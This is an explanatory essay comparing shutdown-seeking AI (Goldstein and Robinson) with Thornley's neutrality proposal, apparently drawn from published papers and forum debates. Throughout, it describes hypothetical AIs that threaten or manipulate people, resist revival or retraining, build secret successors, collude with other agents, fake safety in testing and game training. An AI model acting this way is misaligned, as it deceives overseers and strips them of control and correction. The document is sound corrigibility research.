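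These agents are also impossible to compute, and the conclusions about them change when they have to learn about their environment. AIXI treats each risk it survives as evidence that its environment is safe, and eventually it expects the actions it is taking to carry almost no chance of death. An AI that kept failing to shut down might similarly stop expecting to succeed.

### No need to keep securing the goal

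The second benefit concerns what an AI does after it has reached its goal. Suppose an AI wants to make at least a thousand paperclips, maximises expected utility, and is never completely certain of anything. After making a million paperclips, it might be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. It can become more certain by making more, so it keeps using resources until it is competing with people for them. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. Changing the goal to exactly a thousand paperclips might not help, because the AI could count them over and over.

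An AI that has shut down can't do any of this. Goldstein and Robinson add that it may be impossible for an AI to falsely believe that it has shut down. As Descartes argued, anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. If shutting down means ceasing to exist, an AI that is still thinking can be sure that it hasn't shut down.

This last argument does not fit well with their definition of shutdown in terms of computing power. An AI running just below the threshold might still be thinking, and one running above it could misread its own usage. The simpler point, that an AI can't act after it shuts down, holds however shutdown is defined, as long as it stops the AI from acting. But this leaves open what the AI might do beforehand.

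Goldstein and Robinson consider whether an AI might disempower humanity before attempting shutdown, for fear that its first attempt will fail and people will then prevent it from trying again. They reply that people might well stop the AI from disempowering them, so simply attempting shutdown is more reliable. If people noticed what the AI was doing, they could also just let it shut down.

One commenter on the 2023 draft raised a harder version of the problem, in which the AI wants to be off permanently and fears that people will revive it. Suppose it thinks a plain attempt to shut down would certainly work, but that there is a 10% chance of someone turning it back on. The plain attempt then gives it a 90% chance of staying off. That is better than first disabling everyone who might revive it if doing so has an 80% chance of success, but worse if the chance is 95%. Goldstein and Robinson's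 reply therefore works best for AIs that are too weak to take over. Letting the AI shut down would also not remove its fear of revival.

Goldstein and Robinson think an AI whose goal is temporary shutdown might set up cyber defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off, especially if it also wanted to make paperclips. Training might also accidentally produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible, which they think would be particularly prone to entrenchment.

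### A tripwire for dangerous abilities

Goldstein and Robinson suggest that the biggest advantage of their proposal may be the warning it provides. If a deployed AI gains a dangerous ability, it uses that ability to shut itself down, so its developers learn of the ability without having to monitor for it. Even an AI that shuts down before doing any work shows them that its environment needs improving.

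Goldstein and Robinson doubt that the goal of shutting down would give an AI an extra reason to acquire dangerous abilities, since such abilities are useful for most goals. They expect a shutdown-seeking AI to use them only to shut down. In their 2023 draft, they also suggested giving the AI the conditional goal of shutting down if it can. An AI without the dangerous abilities needed to shut itself down would meet this goal automatically, so it would have no reason to acquire them. But for the same reason, it would not be motivated to work for access to the shutdown button.

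Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the tripwire to guarantee safety. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. In addition:

- developers must test an AI with abilities between these two levels before they try anything stronger;
- that AI must escape and press the button immediately;
- people must then stop building stronger AIs.

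If these assumptions hold, nobody will build a dangerous AI, because a weaker one will already have shut itself down and given the warning. Conitzer admits that they are strong. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability when they design the sandbox, or abilities might improve too suddenly for the test to come in time. People might also respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the AI does its job, which would defeat the purpose.

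A tripwire that goes off late could itself cause harm. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI that people come to depend on, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to shut down. Going back to an earlier model might not help if the shutdown relied on a newly publicised discovery, because the earlier model could use it too. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI will either solve right away or never solve.

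### Successors and copies

A shutdown-seeking AI might build other AIs that do not seek shutdown. If people promise to shut it down once it has produced enough paperclips, for example, it could build helpers to speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to be as wary of badly designed helpers as people are. Since a shutdown goal is a general way of making an agent safe, they think the AI might well give its helpers the same goal.

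When Goldstein made this argument in the discussion of his and Robinson's draft, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked why the AI should care what another AI does after it shuts down, since that makes no difference to whether its own goal is met. Another commenter imagined an AI that keeps a helper under control just long enough to earn its own shutdown, after which the helper breaks free. These objections seem right. People want safe helpers partly because they will have to live with them, but a shutdown-seeking AI needs its helpers to behave only until it is off.

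Gwern also asked what "itself" would mean for AutoGPT, an early program that repeatedly called a language model to pursue a goal. Shutting itself off could mean ending one run of the model, stopping every running copy, or erasing every stored copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It is also unclear whether a retrained version would count as the same AI.

Goldstein answered that an agent with human-level general intelligence would have some idea of what counted as itself. He felt more confident about generative agents, which combine a language model with a written record of their experience. Shutdown for these agents could mean that nothing new enters the record. Gwern replied that such an agent could still act while its record was frozen, for instance by writing programs that break into other computers and copy the agent there.

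In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson recognise that an AI with a mistaken view of its identity could be dangerous. It might think it ceases to exist whenever it changes, or it might regard all its copies, and even similar AIs, as itself and try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all off. Goldstein and Robinson say it will be important for the AI not to develop such ideas, but they do not explain how to prevent it. An AI with too narrow an idea of itself would also leave its copies running. Shutdown is therefore harder to define than the threshold on computing power suggests.

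Even a shutdown-seeking AI with the right idea of itself might help other AIs shut down before shutting down itself. Conitzer points out that, under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the AI helps similar AIs shut down, that is evidence that they will do the same for it. He suggests that the AI's goal could be to shut down without help from other AIs.

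### Losing or lacking the goal

Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. It would therefore lack part of what Soares and his coauthors meant by corrigibility. Goldstein and Robinson argue that it would still be safe, because it would let people shut it down.

They also say that the proposal does little about a dangerous AI that behaves safely during testing so that its makers will release it. The proposal also doesn't prevent an AI's goals from changing later. People's desires sometimes change on a whim, and sometimes people change them deliberately, as when they fight an addiction. An AI whose desires could change in these ways might lose its desire to shut down. Conitzer worries that a sufficiently capable AI might start to value its own survival, or learning about the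 world, for its own sake.

In any of these cases, the tripwire could give false reassurance. An AI that can break codes but does not want the button will leave the safe closed, just like an AI that cannot break codes.

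## Where the two proposals part on usefulness, threats and training

Thornley's published criticism of shutdown-seeking AI is a few sentences long and concerns usefulness rather than safety. In a 2024 forum post, he grants that an agent with a reason to cause its own shutdown would still let people turn it off. But he thinks it would be less useful, especially because it might deliberately behave in ways people dislike so that they press the shutdown button. In his 2025 paper, he says that such agents "are unlikely to be of much use". In both works, he refers readers to Goldstein and Robinson for the opposite view but doesn't discuss their design.

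Goldstein and Robinson do not cite Thornley in their paper, which *Philosophical Studies* accepted in December 2023. They respond to Soares and his coauthors, who had warned that shutdown-seeking agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. Misbehaving to get the button pressed is one form of such manipulation, so their replies are also relevant to Thornley's objection.

A neutral agent would have no such motive. Causing shutdown takes time and resources, just as preventing it does, so by Thornley's reasoning the agent would almost never do either.

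### Working for shutdown or misbehaving for it

A shutdown-seeking AI does its job only because doing so leads to shutdown, so any other way to get shut down could draw it away from the job. Goldstein and Robinson see two risks if the AI manipulates people. The manipulation might harm them, making the AI unsafe, or they might keep shutting it down, making it useless. They add that the same problem arises with any ability that the barriers allow to grow too far. For example, an AI that learned to hack might use the skill to annoy or frighten people into turning it off.

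Goldstein and Robinson mainly reply that developers can fail and try again. Suppose an AI is meant to produce cute pictures of animals but produces disturbing ones so that its users will turn it off. The users do so, and the developers build a new version that gains less from disturbing pictures than from cute ones. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that effective barriers are impossible. They doubt this would be easy to show, though they leave the possibility open for superintelligent agents. They also suggest that shutdown-seeking AIs that have already passed vetting could help design the barriers for new ones.

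Disturbing pictures are an easy case, because people notice them at once and they do little lasting damage. The reply is weaker if the AI's first misdeed is serious. It also relies on developers to learn the right lesson each time. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer says it might make sense to restart such an AI if people had first studied what happened and learned enough to feel comfortable continuing. Even then, he thinks something is likely to go wrong eventually, for instance because a dangerous ability emerges unexpectedly.

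A slow shutdown, as Goldstein and Robinson call it, is one way to make misbehaviour less attractive. Developers cut the AI's computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating people or speed up its shutdown. The AI may then judge that doing its job is the better way to get shut down.

Suppose, for illustration, that immediate shutdown is worth 1 to the AI and that each step of waiting multiplies that value by 0.9.

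| Route | When shutdown comes | Probability that it comes | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Step 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.33 |
| Misbehave, with fast shutdown | Step 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73 |
| Misbehave, with slow shutdown | Step 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.11 |

The AI misbehaves only if shutdown is fast. Even delaying shutdown to step 10 would be enough to make it work instead, since misbehaviour would then be worth about 0.31.

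This works only because the AI is impatient. An AI that did not care how soon it was shut down would compare only the probabilities of shutdown, 0.95 for working and 0.9 for misbehaving, so it would work even without the threat of a slow shutdown. But if misbehaviour led to shutdown 99% of the time, the same AI would misbehave, and no delay would deter it. Its developers would have to make shutdown less likely after misbehaviour, so they would have to be prepared to leave a misbehaving AI running indefinitely at low power. They would also have to keep its computing power above the threshold that counts as shutdown, because otherwise the punishment would achieve the AI's goal.

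In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson suggested a different sanction. The AI's goal would be to reach a "happy" shutdown and avoid a "sad" one. Each would have its own button, and people could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad shutdown. This would be somewhat less simple than making shutdown the only goal.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer suggests that a shutdown trigger on a website could also give the AI a harmless way to use its powers of persuasion, because it would only need to get someone to visit the site.

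### Using shutdown-seeking AI only in development

Even with good barriers, an AI that sometimes shuts down before finishing its work is worth less to its owner. Goldstein and Robinson call this loss a safety tax and warn that some firms would avoid it by building more dangerous AIs. Thorstad uses the term more broadly, arguing that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax on performance.

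Goldstein and Robinson propose a two-step plan to avoid the tax. Developers would first build shutdown-seeking AIs and use them to check that their development process was safe. They would then use that process to build and deploy AIs with other goals, such as making paperclips. The deployed AIs would have no incentive to manipulate their users into turning them off, and developers would already have had many chances to find mistakes.

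Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the deployed AIs would no longer act as tripwires for dangerous abilities. A deployed AI whose goal is to make paperclips would also have the usual reason to resist shutdown. The plan addresses the objection that shutdown-seeking AI is useless by keeping it in the laboratory, so the deployed AI still needs another solution to the shutdown problem, which Thornley's proposal could provide.

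### Threats

In their 2023 draft, Goldstein and Robinson argued that successful manipulation would not significantly harm people, because it would only result in the AI shutting down. A commenter objected that the AI might do harm in order to be shut down. Many of the tasks people would want an advanced AI to do, such as automating alignment research, are very hard, and it would be far easier for the AI to fail so catastrophically that people turned it off.

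The commenter compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. One wants $100 for a staples factory, and the other wants to be shut down. The first AI risks something by making its threat, because people could respond by switching it off, and it could then make no more staples. Switching off the second AI grants its demand, so it risks nothing.

People also have more reason to give in to the second AI, because once they shut it down, they can be more confident that the danger is over. If they pay for the staples factory, they have to trust the first AI to keep its word.

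Another commenter replied that the risk was no greater than with any other goal that depends on what people do. They suggested that people commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. This would end the AI's immediate usefulness but push developers towards better alignment over time.

The first commenter saw no compelling reason for the AI to threaten harm without causing it, since causing a great deal of harm would make shutdown more likely. A firm commitment to comply with threats would give the AI a reason, because it could then get shut down without carrying them out. But a threat would also become the quickest way to get shut down, so the AI might never do any work.

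Slow shutdown could help here. Cutting the AI's computing power would stop it from carrying out most threats without fulfilling its goal of being shut down. This would not help against harm the AI had arranged in advance, such as a bomb set to go off unless the AI was completely shut down.

A neutral agent would not threaten people in order to be shut down, and people could switch it off to end any other threat it made. But unlike the AI that wants staples, a neutral agent would not be deterred by the prospect of being switched off.

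### The recklessness of neutral agents

Thornley illustrates this lack of deterrence with a case called Work or Steal. An agent that wants to make money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it will make another $100, but stealing makes early shutdown very likely.

| | Shutdown at timestep 2 | Shutdown at timestep 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (probability 0.01) | $101 (probability 0.99) | $100 |
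| Steal | $2 (probability 0.99) | $102 (probability 0.01) | $3 |

A neutral agent compares the options within each column, so it steals. The user can expect to be $97 worse off.

Thornley counts this as a downside of Neutrality, but says that any approach short of Full Alignment will produce agents that sometimes do things people dislike. This agent at least lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it. If it learns to avoid illegal actions, so that stealing is worth 0 rather than 2 at the first timestep, working becomes better in both columns (1 against 0, and 101 against 100). Some researchers fear that people will have only one chance to align a powerful AI, because a misaligned one will not let them try again. Thornley argues that with his proposal, only POST has to be right the first time.

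In his 2024 post, Thornley argues that a shutdownable agent has to be reckless in this way. Suppose an agent knows that people are about to shut it down. It can focus on making money, which earns more now but leaves shutdown very likely, or spend some effort disabling the button, which earns less now but makes a long and profitable life likely. Focusing on money offers the same amounts at the same probabilities as stealing, and disabling the button offers the same as working. An agent that cares only about money has to treat the two choices alike, so if the chance of a longer life keeps it from stealing, that chance will also lead it to disable the button.

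Retraining avoids this problem by giving the agent something besides money to care about. A dislike of theft changes the agent's choice between working and stealing but not its choice about the button.

The defence resembles Goldstein and Robinson's claim that failure is safe, and has the same weakness, because shutting an agent down does not undo what it has already done. But a neutral agent does harm when that helps it get something else, and has no reason to make the harm worse than that requires, whereas a shutdown-seeking AI may have a reason to make the harm as alarming as it can.

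Retraining also depends on people noticing what the agent has done. A neutral agent won't usually spend resources on hiding its behaviour, since the main benefit would be to delay shutdown. But a review in the comments on Thornley's post, which a later commenter attributed to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes an exception. An agent that wants paperclips could secretly build a successor to continue making them. If people found out, they would shut down the agent and also fight the successor. A neutral agent would not spend resources to avoid shutdown. But even if it was not shut down, it would do better with a successor that nobody was fighting, so it would have a reason to keep the successor secret.

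Thornley called this a nice point and said he would think more about such cases. He suggested that if the agent acted openly and wasn't shut down, this would be good news for the agent, because it would be a sign that people were willing to cooperate. Like his reply about survival as evidence of power, this is a prediction about what the agent will believe.

Two other commenters raised cases in which an agent could resist shutdown without giving anything up. In the first, a highly persuasive model can, with no extra effort, phrase its answers to make its user more reluctant to press the button. Thornley replied that the agent would have no preference between this phrasing and another and would choose at random, so it would not reliably delay shutdown. In the second, two agents agree to compensate each other for whatever they give up by resisting. Thornley thought this was a real concern,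 but noted that neither agent would make sacrifices to hide the offer. If people noticed it, they could shut down the agent that had made it, and the other would lose its reason to resist.

### Would the training generalise?

In the discussion of Goldstein and Robinson's draft, Gwern argued that rewarding an AI for pressing a shutdown button would not make a model like DeepMind's Gato, which learned many different tasks, seek shutdown in general. The model would learn to press the button only in the environment that rewarded it. Anywhere else, it would detect the difference almost at once and have no reason to look for a button. Gwern raised the same objection to ordering an obedient AI not to shut down, arguing that the model would learn this contradiction as one more special case.

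Goldstein replied that some newer agents, built on language models, have their goals stated in English, so developers could tell such an agent that its goal is to be shut down. Gwern answered that the language models inside these agents are the same kind of system as Gato and learn in the same way. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer also points out that a prompt is not the only thing that shapes what a language model does. Stating the goal in English makes it easier to communicate but does not ensure that the AI will pursue it.

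The reviewer of Thornley's post raised a similar doubt about neutrality. Thornley wants to train agents in artificial situations and have them stay neutral in the real world, which the reviewer thought would require an enormous degree of generalisation. If training could generalise that far, the reviewer argued, developers could make an AI safe by training it to be honest. The reviewer also thought neutrality was unnatural for an AI to learn, because the agent must consider what would happen if people failed to shut it down after it had done something outrageous, and it would never meet such cases in training.

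Thornley replied that POST is a simple rule. Any capable agent will keep track of how long it stays operational, so to satisfy POST it only needs to check whether two outcomes differ in that length of time and choose at random if they do. Neutrality then follows from principles that he expects any competent agent to learn.

Thornley thinks honesty is harder to teach than POST. An AI rewarded for true answers might learn to report the truth, or it might learn to report what its trainers believe. The trainers cannot reward the first rule over the second, because they cannot identify cases in which their own beliefs are false. But if they suspect that an agent has learned a rule other than POST, they can construct situations in which the two rules lead to different behaviour, and reward the behaviour that fits POST.

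Thornley's proposal is not clearly simpler than Goldstein and Robinson's, since the goal of shutting down is also simple and makes no reference to human preferences. Thornley has more evidence on generalisation. The language models that Cullen and colleagues trained also chose at random on new kinds of task, while Goldstein and Robinson report no experiments. But in those tasks the models were still told what each option would lead to.

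Another commenter described how an agent might earn full reward without learning to be neutral. It could pick a length at random at the start of each run, then do everything possible to make the run last exactly that long, including killing anyone who might interfere. Thornley accepted the point but replied that trainers could detect this by looking at the final layer of the agent's neural network, where one option would be much more active than the others if the agent had already chosen. He said they could then train the network directly to give the options equal weight at that moment.

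Thornley also wants to begin training for POST at the start of reinforcement learning, when the agent is unlikely to be capable of deception. If it never comes to prefer longer lives, it will have no reason to pretend to be neutral later. The reviewer objected that further training could still change the agent's preferences and make it deceptive.

The reviewer also used Thornley's argument about honesty to challenge his own proposal. An agent might learn to be neutral about shutdown only in situations where people are in control. In training, this rule would produce the same behaviour as real neutrality. The difference would appear only if the agent had a chance to seize a great deal of power and people no longer understood what was going on. In his last reply, Thornley denies that his proposal depends on generalisation that far, but he does not address this case. Trainers could simulate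 such a situation, but a capable agent might recognise the simulation, and trainers could not create the real situation without first losing control.
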